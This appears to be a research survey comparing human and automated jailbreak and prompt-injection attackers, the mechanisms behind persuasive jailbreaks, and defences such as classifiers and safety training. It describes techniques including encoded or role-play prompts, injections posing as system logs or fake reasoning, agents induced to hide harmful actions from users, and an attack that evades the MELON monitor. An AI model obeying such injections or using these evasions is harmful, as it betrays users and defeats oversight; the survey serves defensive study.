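Comparing individuals is fairer, but the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios are too few to represent the rest and were probably unusually committed. They also divided their effort unevenly between scenarios. Other conditions favoured the search. The contest hid the models' names and did not tell participants that some agents had defences, whereas the search received the detector's score when it attacked a defence that filtered suspicious text. Participants also earned more points for shorter attacks, which gave them a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked instead of moving on to another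 scenario.

### What the search and a learned attacker came up with

The search encoded its instructions in schemes such as Base64, misspelled words, switched languages, and wrote in formats from computer code to poetry. It also disguised instructions as system logs or as a record of a task the agent had already completed. The researchers say that "at a glance" they noticed no completely new strategy.

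The 16 successful injections printed for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, are less varied. All are in readable language, and nearly all present the same unwanted email as a step in an official procedure, such as an audit log, a data check or a notice to an event's organiser. Many also claim authority by posing as a system directive or company policy. These injections are persuasion in the strict sense because they give the agent a reason to act. None uses a character or a story, the most common type of technique in the early jailbreak collections.

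In the same study, the researchers also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, and this one did use fiction. The attacker started from a model without safety training. In each session it made five attempts at a request and received the target's answer and a score after each one. The researchers updated it according to its best scores. They also gave the attacker a description of each defence, taken from the paper that introduced that defence.

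The learned attacker's jailbreaks succeeded on 98% of the HarmBench requests it tried against RPO, a defence that adds protective text to the prompt. In the printed example, the attacker claims to be writing a spy thriller, introduces a disillusioned scientist and insists that the material is purely fictional. Against models trained to resist prompt injections, it mostly disguised its prompts as system-level instructions, similar to the privilege escalation prompts on Jailbreak Chat that claimed a special mode.

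The kind of target may therefore influence the choice of tactic more than the kind of attacker does. A story can make a harmful answer seem acceptable, but it gives an office assistant little reason to send an email. The printed examples are too few to test this properly, and the researchers may have picked them for being easy to understand.

Two other findings look less like human tactics. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Given a description of MELON, the search found injections that took effect only in the first run. The learned attacker found that repeating a phrase many times raised its score against another defence. The researchers dismissed this as a flaw in the scoring, because the repetition exploited a tendency of language models without showing that the defence had failed. Excluding such results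 is reasonable, but it can remove some of a program's strangest tactics before anyone compares them with human ones.

These results support coverage more strongly than PsychJail's do, because the researchers describe the search as working without specific human guidance on strategy. But the researchers did not measure coverage. No one labelled the human and automated attacks with the same scheme, and the researchers compared the search's strategies with everything in the literature and on the internet, a far broader standard than a jailbreak collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably trained on much of that material too, so it is still hard to tell recall from discovery. The contest's data would allow a better test, since it contains human and automated attacks on the same scenarios. People who did not know whether an attack came from a human or the search could label its tactics, then count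 the tactics that only the search had used.

### Experienced attackers in conversation

People had a much larger lead in an earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The researchers hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 HarmBench requests, for 30 minutes each, and could converse with the model. The researchers compared them with six automated attacks, including PAIR and GCG, all of which send a single message.

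| Defended model | Human red-teamers | Any of six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

RR is the "circuit breakers" defence, and CYGNET is a related proprietary defence. Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing the automated and human results for CYGNET, because the automated results come from the defence's original paper, which may have used a different system prompt.

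Scoring does not explain the gap. At least one person reviewed every human success, and GPT-4o then had to agree that the answer was harmful, which removed about 6% to 12% of the successes that reviewers had accepted. Automated successes also needed approval from both GPT-4o and a person. Pooling does not explain the gap either, because a request counts as broken in the automated column if any of six attacks worked, while at most three people tried each request.

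The ability to hold a conversation probably explains much more of the gap. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one message, and none of the six automated attacks could send a second message. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, because its code was not yet available. In a later study, Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against circuit breakers, close to the 51.7% that people achieved against the same defence (RR). The two studies counted success differently, but an automated attack that could hold a conversation seems to have closed most of the gap on this defence. The learned attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* later succeeded on every HarmBench request it tried against circuit breakers.

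What people wrote may also explain part of the human advantage. *M2S* (2025) condensed the conversations that Li and colleagues had released into single structured prompts, which succeeded more often than the original conversations. The comparison probably favours the condensed prompts, because Li and colleagues had removed the models' replies before releasing the data. Anyone who replays a conversation therefore gets new replies, which the user's next message may not fit. According to *M2S*, some tactics still worked best as conversations, while those that bury the request among distractions worked better in a single prompt.

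The red-teamers labelled each success with its main tactic, from a list of seven. Three tactics worked on all four models. "Obfuscation" hides the harmful content among symbols, synonyms or harmless questions. "Hidden intention streamline" is a series of messages that each look harmless but add up to a harmful request, much like Crescendo. "Direct request" means asking outright. "Request framing", which covers fictional, urgent and emotional settings, is the closest of the seven to persuasion.

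Comments from the red-teamers suggest that the best tactic depended on the defence. RR produced gibberish when certain words came up, so the red-teamers invented new names for forbidden things. One person found that acting innocent worked well on RR and aggressive tactics were almost useless. Another had success on LAT with innocence, fiction and appeals to authority, although a colleague found LAT unusually resistant to fiction. A third got past CYGNET with a familiar appeal to expertise, using a fake scholarly article written by another language model as evidence.

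Automated results only partly predicted which defences would withstand human attackers. The three open models ranked in the same order under both kinds of attack, with RR the most resistant and DERTA the least. CYGNET had the best automated result, but people broke it more often than RR. Its 0% success rate for automated attacks greatly understated the risk from human attackers.

### When automated users did better

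*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of a hacking-challenge platform, seems to show the opposite. It covers 1,674 users who made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, mostly between early 2024 and early 2025. A typical challenge was to trick a chatbot into revealing secret text or the contents of a protected database. Users who worked entirely by hand solved 47.6% of the challenges they attempted, while those who used any automation solved 69.5%.

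The automated users do not seem to have picked easier challenges. The published rates imply that users working by hand would have solved about 48% if they had spread their efforts over the challenges in the same proportions as automated users, and they actually solved almost exactly that share. Automated users also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often only a handful of automated users had tried the challenge.

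Persistence is a more likely explanation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual ones averaged 8. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, that difference alone would raise a session's chance of success from about 8% to 99%. Persistence also helped determine which sessions counted as automated. Mulla and colleagues started by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A visitor who gave up after three tries therefore usually counted as a manual failure.

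Skill may matter as well. Users chose whether to automate, and only about 5% did. Someone who can write a program to attack a chatbot probably knows more about language models than the average user, and 41% of all users never solved a challenge. To separate the effect of skill from that of automation, researchers would have to randomly assign similar users to work by hand or with a program.

Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated testing, but users who mixed the two solved 63.1% of challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who only used automation. This does not show that mixing is worse, because people may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, which would leave the mixed group with harder cases. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6, but selection affects this comparison too, since few people would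 write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes.

How one counts matters as much here as in the 29-scenario contest:

| Measure | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Success of an average user on a challenge | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Challenges that at least one user solved | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The second row uses the contest's pooling rule, under which automation's advantage almost disappears. The manual group was far larger, and its size helped it just as the number of participants had helped in the contest.

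The task also explains part of the difference from Li and colleagues' results. On the platform, a program can check at once whether it has found the secret, so it can easily try hundreds of small variations. In one case, an automated session reached a protected database table on its 614th request, after many changes to its wording and code. With a jailbreak, someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful and complete. People can also change the subject or rebuild trust when a conversation goes badly, which none of the six programs in Li and colleagues' comparison could do.

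"Automated" also refers to different things in the two studies. Li and colleagues compared professionals with existing attacks run on their default settings. The automated attackers on the platform were people who had written or adapted their own programs and could change them when an approach failed. In both studies, the more skilled people probably did better.

Automating attacks now takes less skill. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a newer tool from Dreadnode, the company behind the platform. The tool is an agent that takes a goal in plain language and chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt. Its most severe result against Meta's Llama Scout came from having the model adopt the persona of a safety researcher, a familiar combination of role-play and claimed expertise. Dreadnode develops attack software,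 so it has an interest in results that favour automation.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

More recent comparisons use a contest run by the security company Gray Swan in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded if it made an agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hide this from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded. The rate was lowest on Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, but participants together still broke 13 of 37 scenarios on that model.

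Wallace and colleagues tested their attackers on scenarios from this contest. GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers when it could write only one attack, and did better when it could test attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the human red-teamers did. This reverses the result of the 29-scenario comparison, plausibly because GPT-Red is a stronger attacker. Its training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, while the 2025 search relied on a general-purpose model with no special training in attacks.

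The human results also show only what people could do in late 2025. Gray Swan had repeated the contest several times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and participants may have improved. GPT-Red sometimes had information that people lacked, such as the probabilities the target assigned to its words.

Dziemian and colleagues had language models sort the contest's human attacks into 27 strategies. A fake chain of thought had the highest success rate. It is the same basic tactic as the imitated reasoning that Wallace and colleagues describe as new. People had already used it in nearly 14,000 contest submissions, so a collection of human attacks from late 2025 would have predicted GPT-Red's use of it. GPT-Red's version may be more elaborate. It is unclear whether GPT-Red found the idea independently, because Gray Swan shared the contest's attacks on each company's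 models with that company, and the model OpenAI started from when it trained GPT-Red may have learned from them.

Persuasion succeeded almost as often as fake reasoning, which worked 4.3% of the time. Telling the agent to stop thinking critically worked 4.1% of the time, and promises of reward or threats of punishment 4.0%. These gaps are too small to rank the strategies, especially since some participants repeated one approach many times. Threats did relatively well, although they were among the weaker techniques in Zeng and colleagues' scan of GPT-3.5. The most widely successful template told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and close variants of it worked in 21 scenarios. It closely resembles the "Virtualization" prompts that people shared in 2023.

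By late 2026, recorded human attacks had mostly stopped working. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks from the Gray Swan contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but that their own automated attacker still succeeded. It runs several teams of AI agents at once, gives each team a starting strategy, and lets the agents post notes and see each other's best attempts. This gives it some of the advantages that a crowd of people had over the single search in 2025, because one agent can succeed where others are stuck and share what it learned. More capable attacker models also succeeded more often against every target.

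These results do not show that the swarm would beat people today. The figure of less than 1% comes from replaying old attacks, and a person facing a new model could write new ones. The swarm also attacked different scenarios, in which the goal was a random harmless action, so a model could not resist by recognising the action as dangerous. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Gemini's external safeguards. A fair comparison would give new human contestants and the swarm the same scenarios and total number of attempts. It would also need to include jailbreaks, because all of these 2026 comparisons concern prompt injection.

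## Why persuasive prompts work and carry over between models

People and automated attackers often end up using similar tactics, and some of these tactics work on models from several companies. Human-written prompts can help predict attacks that nobody has written yet if many kinds of jailbreak exploit the same weakness, but they are much less useful if each kind exploits a different one.

### Three explanations

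One explanation is *learned compliance*, the idea that models have picked up the human habit of giving in to social pressure. Meincke and colleagues point to patterns in human writing and to human feedback. Raters reward answers that seem polite, helpful and cooperative, which may also teach a model to yield. The researchers consider this the most plausible explanation but say they do not know exactly why persuasion works. If it is right, a social cue should affect the model's response even when the model detects that the request is harmful.

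Another possibility is *misjudged intent*. A persuasive context may make a harmful request look legitimate, as when someone claims to need the information for research. If this explains why persuasion works, the model should register the request as less harmful, and claiming an innocent purpose should work even without social pressure.

The third explanation, *unfamiliar wording*, is that any rewording, even one with no social content, could move a request away from the examples the model learned to refuse. If this is right, neutral paraphrases should work about as well as persuasive ones.

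Unfamiliar wording cannot fully explain why persuasive prompts work. In Meincke and colleagues' authority test, compliance rose when Marie Curie replaced a stranger in the prompt, a change of only a few words. A change of context can also make a model harder to jailbreak. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports tests of ordinary role prompts that users had shared online. Telling a model to act as a philosophy tutor raised jailbreak success by 50 percentage points, while telling it to act as an engineer who optimises code lowered it by 10. Neither role is an appeal to the model, so context can have a large effect without persuasion.

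### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Researchers can test these explanations in open models by examining activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token as the model processes a prompt. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones gives a direction that represents harmfulness. The further a prompt's activations lie along this direction, the more strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful.

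In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in models' activations. The harm signal is clearest at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal signal at the end of the fixed formatting that follows it. To check that the two directions differ, they asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the activations towards harmfulness changed the answers to "Certainly", while pushing them towards refusal generally left the answers at "No".

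They then examined three kinds of successful jailbreak: persuasive rewrites, optimised gibberish suffixes and reusable templates. The table shows how many of these prompts the models still registered as harmful, meaning that the prompts produced activations closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones.

| Target model | Suffixes | Templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
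| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

On the two Llama models, persuasion was far more likely than the other methods to make a request register as harmless, which supports misjudged intent as an explanation. On Qwen2, templates did this more often than persuasion. Even on Llama 3, about two-thirds of the successful persuasive prompts still registered as harmful, so misjudged intent cannot explain all of persuasion's success. Learned compliance could explain the rest.

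The models may also have judged some of the persuasive prompts correctly, because some of Zeng and colleagues' rewrites had softened the request and made it less harmful. Zhao and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so they would also have counted an acceptable answer to a milder question.

### What role-play changes

Role-play seems to leave more of the harm signal intact. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed harmful requests in four invented professional settings, such as military intelligence or an academic analysis of threats, and paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic. On four open models, refusal rates for the harmful requests fell from 41–99% to about 10% or less.

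The researchers measured how much of the usual difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests remained. When role-play overcame a refusal, 75% to 80% of the difference remained at the request, but only 9% to 14% remained at the start of the answer. When the model still refused, 26% to 30% remained at the start of the answer. These figures cover three of the models.

Such settings give the model a professional reason to help, so if it were misjudging intent, the difference at the request would be much weaker. The result does not rule out misjudged intent, because a model could distinguish a harmful topic from a harmless one and still treat both as acceptable in a professional setting.

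The persona contributed relatively little. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task, rules and format. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 54. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12. Much apparent role-play may therefore work by giving the model instructions to follow, a mechanism Wei and colleagues call competing objectives.

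Changing the activations where the answer begins also changed the models' behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Reversing the scenario's average effect on these activations made all four models refuse harmful requests more often, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 points on Llama and 87 on Gemma. These activations seem to carry a general tendency to refuse as well as information about harm.

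### One mechanism or several

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026). They collected 26 types of jailbreak, including role-play, style rules and optimised suffixes, but no persuasive rewrites or Base64. For each effective type, they calculated the average change it made to the model's activations on harmful requests.

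On four easily jailbroken models, these changes pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For prompts that had worked, subtracting the change for one jailbreak type cut average success across all types from 100% to 14% or less. Subtracting a random change of the same size left it at 57% to 71%. Even subtracting the change caused by gibberish suffixes could block readable jailbreaks.

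A weaker harm signal explains part of this overlap. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction before subtracting a change, 48% of jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B still worked, compared with 2% when they did not remove it. On MPT 7B, removing it made almost no difference. The size of the drop in the harm signal did not predict success, since prompts that surrounded the request with poems lowered the signal more than most but were among the less successful types.

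Blocking several jailbreaks with one intervention does not prove that they all work the same way. Subtracting a jailbreak's effect from the model's activations moves them back towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. This could restore refusals regardless of how the jailbreak worked.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found three distinct patterns on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

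| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (human-written persona) | Stays active | Suppressed |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | Suppressed | Stays active |
| CodeAttack (request hidden in code) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

With DAN and PAIR, the harm signal was strong again once the model was writing its answer. PAIR's pattern is puzzling because a model with an active refusal signal should refuse. The two signals therefore cannot fully explain the model's behavior.

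Some of the disagreement between these studies may be a matter of degree. If role-play leaves roughly three-quarters of the harm signal intact, researchers can correctly report both that the signal falls and that the model still registers harm.

Optimised suffixes act close to where Chowdhury and colleagues found the largest effect of role-play. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces their effect to the formatting tokens just before the answer. Copying part of the model's internal computation at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed ones succeed. The *JailbreakLens* paper by He, Wang and colleagues (2024), which is separate from Feng and colleagues' study of the same short title, also found that every strategy it tested weakened signals of refusal and strengthened signals of agreement, though to different degrees.

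The evidence best fits a partly shared mechanism. Most jailbreaks seem to weaken refusal shortly before the answer begins. Role-play and suffixes mainly affect refusal, while persuasion more often lowers the harm signal too. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) reports that adding personas to Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts raised success by a further 10% to 30%. We would expect this if personas and persuasion worked differently, but they could also work the same way and add to each other's effect.

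### Similar models share weaknesses

A jailbreak transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was made for. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied transfer on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, about two million in total. Five of the jailbreak types were persuasion techniques from Zeng and colleagues' list.

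The researchers measured the similarity of two models without using any harmful prompts. They gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's activations. Similarity is then

shared neighbour pairs ÷ all neighbour pairs found in either model

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

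For each pair of models, the researchers tested how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed at least once in ten tries on the other. Predictions were better for more similar models, and no highly similar pair had poor predictions. Some dissimilar pairs also had good predictions, so similarity is not necessary for transfer. The relationship between similarity and prediction quality was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues plot it but do not report a single correlation coefficient. Their measure shows whether the same prompts tend to work on both models, but not how often they work.

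Jailbreaks may transfer between similar models only because those models had similar safety training, so the researchers also tried making models more similar themselves. They trained a "student" model using only its own refusals and the answers a "teacher" model from another family gave to harmless requests. In three pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student, including suffixes optimised on it, then worked better on the teacher.

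This suggests that similarity helps cause transfer, but training on refusals may have made the student harder to jailbreak. A prompt would then have had to be more effective to count as strong, and more effective prompts should work better on any model, similar or not. Training other students on a third model's answers would help separate the two effects.

The conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. It suggests that attacks in ordinary language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. Differences in ability between models could also explain part of the gap, since a small model that cannot decode a cipher cannot answer the request hidden in it. Persuasive prompts also use ordinary language, but this comparison does not show how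 well they transfer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) instead proposes that transfer depends on where an attack operates. Attacks that directly altered a language model's internal representations jailbroke that model but failed on others, whose representations differed. A written prompt can at least be given to any model. In related tests on models that process images, attacks on internal representations did transfer when the models' representations were similar enough, which agrees with Angell and colleagues.

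Attacks can transfer between models without readable language. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, gibberish suffixes often work on models they were not optimised for. However, in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, transferred suffixes usually worked on GPT-3.5 but never on GPT-4.

Transfer between models does not show which of the three explanations is right. Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit more than gaps in safety training, because transfer increased even though the student model never saw the teacher's answers to harmful requests. But models that represent text in similar ways may also have similar gaps, so unfamiliar wording could produce the same increase.

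### How far human tactics can predict automated ones

Human tactics should best predict automated attacks written in ordinary language, but even there the kind of tactic matters. PAIR suppressed the harm signal in Chua and colleagues' tests, as persuasion often did in Zhao and colleagues' tests, whereas DAN left it active. The early public collections consist mostly of personas, so they may predict automated rewriting less well than the persuasive prompts that people rarely share. However, this comparison combines different models and methods, and PAIR sometimes writes role-play prompts itself.

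A defence may stop attacks that human-written collections don't include. No such collection would contain a suffix found by optimisation, but a defence that strengthens refusal just before the answer might stop both suffixes and role-play. Ciphers and hidden code need separate tests, because ciphers transfer less well and CodeAttack suppressed both signals. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, so the mechanisms could differ in the leading commercial models.

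### Separating persuasion from rewording

Meincke and colleagues' matched controls isolate a social cue within a given context. To find out whether persuasion does more than rewording, an experiment would need several other comparisons, with the same number of tries for each:

| Comparison prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrases, as long and as unusual as the persuasive prompts | Whether unfamiliar wording is enough |
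| The same claimed purpose, without an appeal to authority, emotion or logic | Whether an innocent purpose is enough |
| The original request, word for word, after a persuasive introduction | Whether persuasion works without softening the request |
| The same cue used against the request, such as an expert who advises refusing it | Whether the direction of social pressure matters |

The last comparison separates the explanations most clearly. If models have learned human patterns of compliance, an expert's advice to refuse should lower compliance. If any unfamiliar wording weakens refusal, that advice should raise compliance about as much as an expert's endorsement does.

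Researchers could record the harm signal for the same prompts and ask people to rate how harmful each reworded request is. If the signal falls while people's ratings stay the same, the model has probably underestimated the harm. If both fall, the rewording has probably made the request milder.

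## Defences trained or tested on known jailbreaks

Researchers disagree about why persuasion works, but developers can still train a model to refuse known jailbreaks or use them to test a filter. It is easy to measure how well a defence handles these prompts, but harder to predict how it will handle prompts that attackers write later.

### Training on 262,000 examples

Jiang and colleagues used WildTeaming to generate the WildJailbreak dataset. It contains refusals to about 50,000 plain harmful requests and 83,000 jailbreaks, and helpful answers to about 50,000 plain harmless requests and 79,000 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. One of these harmless jailbreak-style prompts uses code words and includes an instruction to ignore the model's earlier rules, but its question is only why left-handed people might face prejudice.

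The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, and 200,000 examples drawn equally from the four parts. They also trained versions without some of the four parts.

| Safety data added | WildJailbreak test jailbreaks that succeeded | "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks that succeeded | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
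|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| Older public datasets | 67.7% | 27.3% | 66.0% | 0.4% |
| All four parts | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 5.7% | 54.4% |

The full dataset made the model much safer with little loss of usefulness. The model refused four of 250 harmless jailbreak-style prompts, up from two, and 8.8% of harmless plain requests, up from 8.4%. Its score on one test of general ability rose from 5.84 to 6.29, and its win rate on another fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

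The drop to 1.7% is the least informative of these results, because WildTeaming generated both the training and the test jailbreaks. The human-written "Do Anything Now" prompts are a better test of protection, and 14% of them still succeeded.

Training on the older public datasets, which included "Do Anything Now" prompts, more than halved the success rate of that kind of jailbreak. But it hardly changed the success rate of WildJailbreak's prompts, and plain harmful requests succeeded slightly more often than before. Jiang and colleagues suspect that these datasets were poorly suited to this kind of training, so such narrow protection may not be typical of human-written collections.

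Training on harmless jailbreak-style prompts as well as harmful ones seems to reduce both unnecessary refusals and successful jailbreaks. The model trained only on harmful prompts refused over half of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse a style of writing. "Do Anything Now" prompts also succeeded against it 36.7% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the model trained on both kinds. Learning to tell the two kinds apart may have made the second model more sensitive to the request itself, whatever its style. However, these results come from single training runs on an old model, and none of the test prompts were adapted to the trained models.

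### Defences against persuasive prompts

Zeng and colleagues tested seven existing defences against their persuasive prompts. Five of them, which look for signs of an attack, lowered the success rate on GPT-4 only from 92% to between 80% and 88%. These defences often delete or change parts of the prompt and check whether the answer changes. This can expose a gibberish suffix, which may stop working when a few characters change, but a persuasive message still makes sense with a few errors.

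Of the other two, one rewords every prompt before the model answers it, and the other splits the prompt's words into unusual pieces. Both leave the persuasive content in place, so the researchers designed three defences against persuasion. The simplest is a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) stating that the model is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. In the remaining two, a second model reduces the prompt to its central request, which the target model then answers.

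| Defence | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's general ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Rewording | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Splitting words | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| System prompt against persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a specially trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The trained summariser was by far the most effective defence, but it lowered GPT-4's score on ordinary tasks by about a quarter, probably because summaries lose important details. The system prompt barely lowered that score and still blocked more than half of the attacks on GPT-4.

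These defences also worked against attacks that were not designed to persuade. The new system prompt cut PAIR's success rate from 54% to 14% on GPT-4, and that of gibberish suffixes from 86% to 0% on GPT-3.5. The trained summariser kept both success rates at 8% or below on all three models. Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks may work by persuading the model, even when people cannot read them.

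There are simpler explanations. Summarising a prompt removes a gibberish suffix regardless of how the suffix works, and any new system prompt changes the context in which the suffix has to work. The instruction also mentions right and wrong, which could make the model refuse more often in general. Testing an equally long system prompt that does not mention persuasion as a control would help separate these effects.

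The 2% figure also comes from a test that favoured the defences. The researchers applied them to persuasive prompts from their earlier experiment, so the attacker had no chance to adapt. They had also trained the summariser on prompts that an earlier version of the same rewriting program had produced for their first scan. An attacker who knew about the summariser could look for prompts that still seem harmless when summarised.

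### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second*, the study that included the human contest, gave attackers that chance. It tested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defence.

| Approach | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
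|---|---|---|
| Adding instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hiding a check from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |
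| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

By contrast, the fixed attacks supplied with a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

Only RPO and circuit breakers mainly target jailbreaks. The rest target prompt injection, so the study provides limited evidence about persuading a model to answer harmful questions. But both jailbreak defences failed almost completely, even though their designers built them using earlier attacks. The spy-thriller prompt that got past RPO used a kind of framing that people had been sharing since 2022.

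The figures for adaptive attacks apply to a determined attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some cases, access to the detector's confidence score. The study did not estimate how often typical users would succeed. A company might also notice and suspend an account that sent hundreds of suspicious prompts.

### Why fixed sets of prompts overstate safety

A fixed set of jailbreaks mostly contains prompts that worked on earlier models. Once the prompts are public, developers can train on them or write filters for them, and a low success rate may then mean only that the defence recognises them. In an early example, OpenAI appears to have responded to shared jailbreaks in November 2023, but simple rewording made that response less effective.

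The average also measures the wrong thing if an attacker can choose. If *s*(*x*) is the chance that prompt *x* succeeds, a test with *N* prompts reports

average success = [*s*(*x*₁) + *s*(*x*₂) + … + *s*(*x*ₙ)] ÷ *N*

An attacker needs only one prompt with a high *s*(*x*), and that prompt may not be in the test. Suppose one of 1,000 known prompts always works and the others never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, but anyone who finds the working prompt succeeds every time.

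A poor result on a fixed set is therefore more informative than a good one. If a defence fails against prompts that anyone can copy, testers don't need to run a more demanding adaptive test. Passing shows only that the defence can stop attackers who reuse old prompts, which is still useful. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends detectors as one layer of protection because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks.

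### How developers protect their 2026 models

Leading developers now combine several defences instead of relying only on the model to refuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Besides safety training, the company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous hacking content, and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

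Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that only slightly misleads them may unlock nothing worse than routine security work. The system sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This limits what an attacker can gain, even if the older model complies.

In June 2026, the US government ordered restrictions on access to Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* traces the jailbreak to Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The request looks like legitimate work, with no obvious appeal to authority, emotion or social proof. The case shows how seriously governments may treat jailbreaks,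 but it is weak evidence that persuasion is dangerous.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This figure does not measure how well the classifier handles other techniques, because it comes from testing on the attack the classifier was built to stop. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

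Developers can later reduce such effects on harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports an update that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Many of the affected requests were ordinary questions about health or education.

Anthropic has also proposed rating jailbreaks by severity as well as by how often they work. Its draft scale, which covers hacking, measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. A persuasive message that anyone could write would score high on the last two. But if it produced only information available elsewhere, its overall rating would normally be zero.

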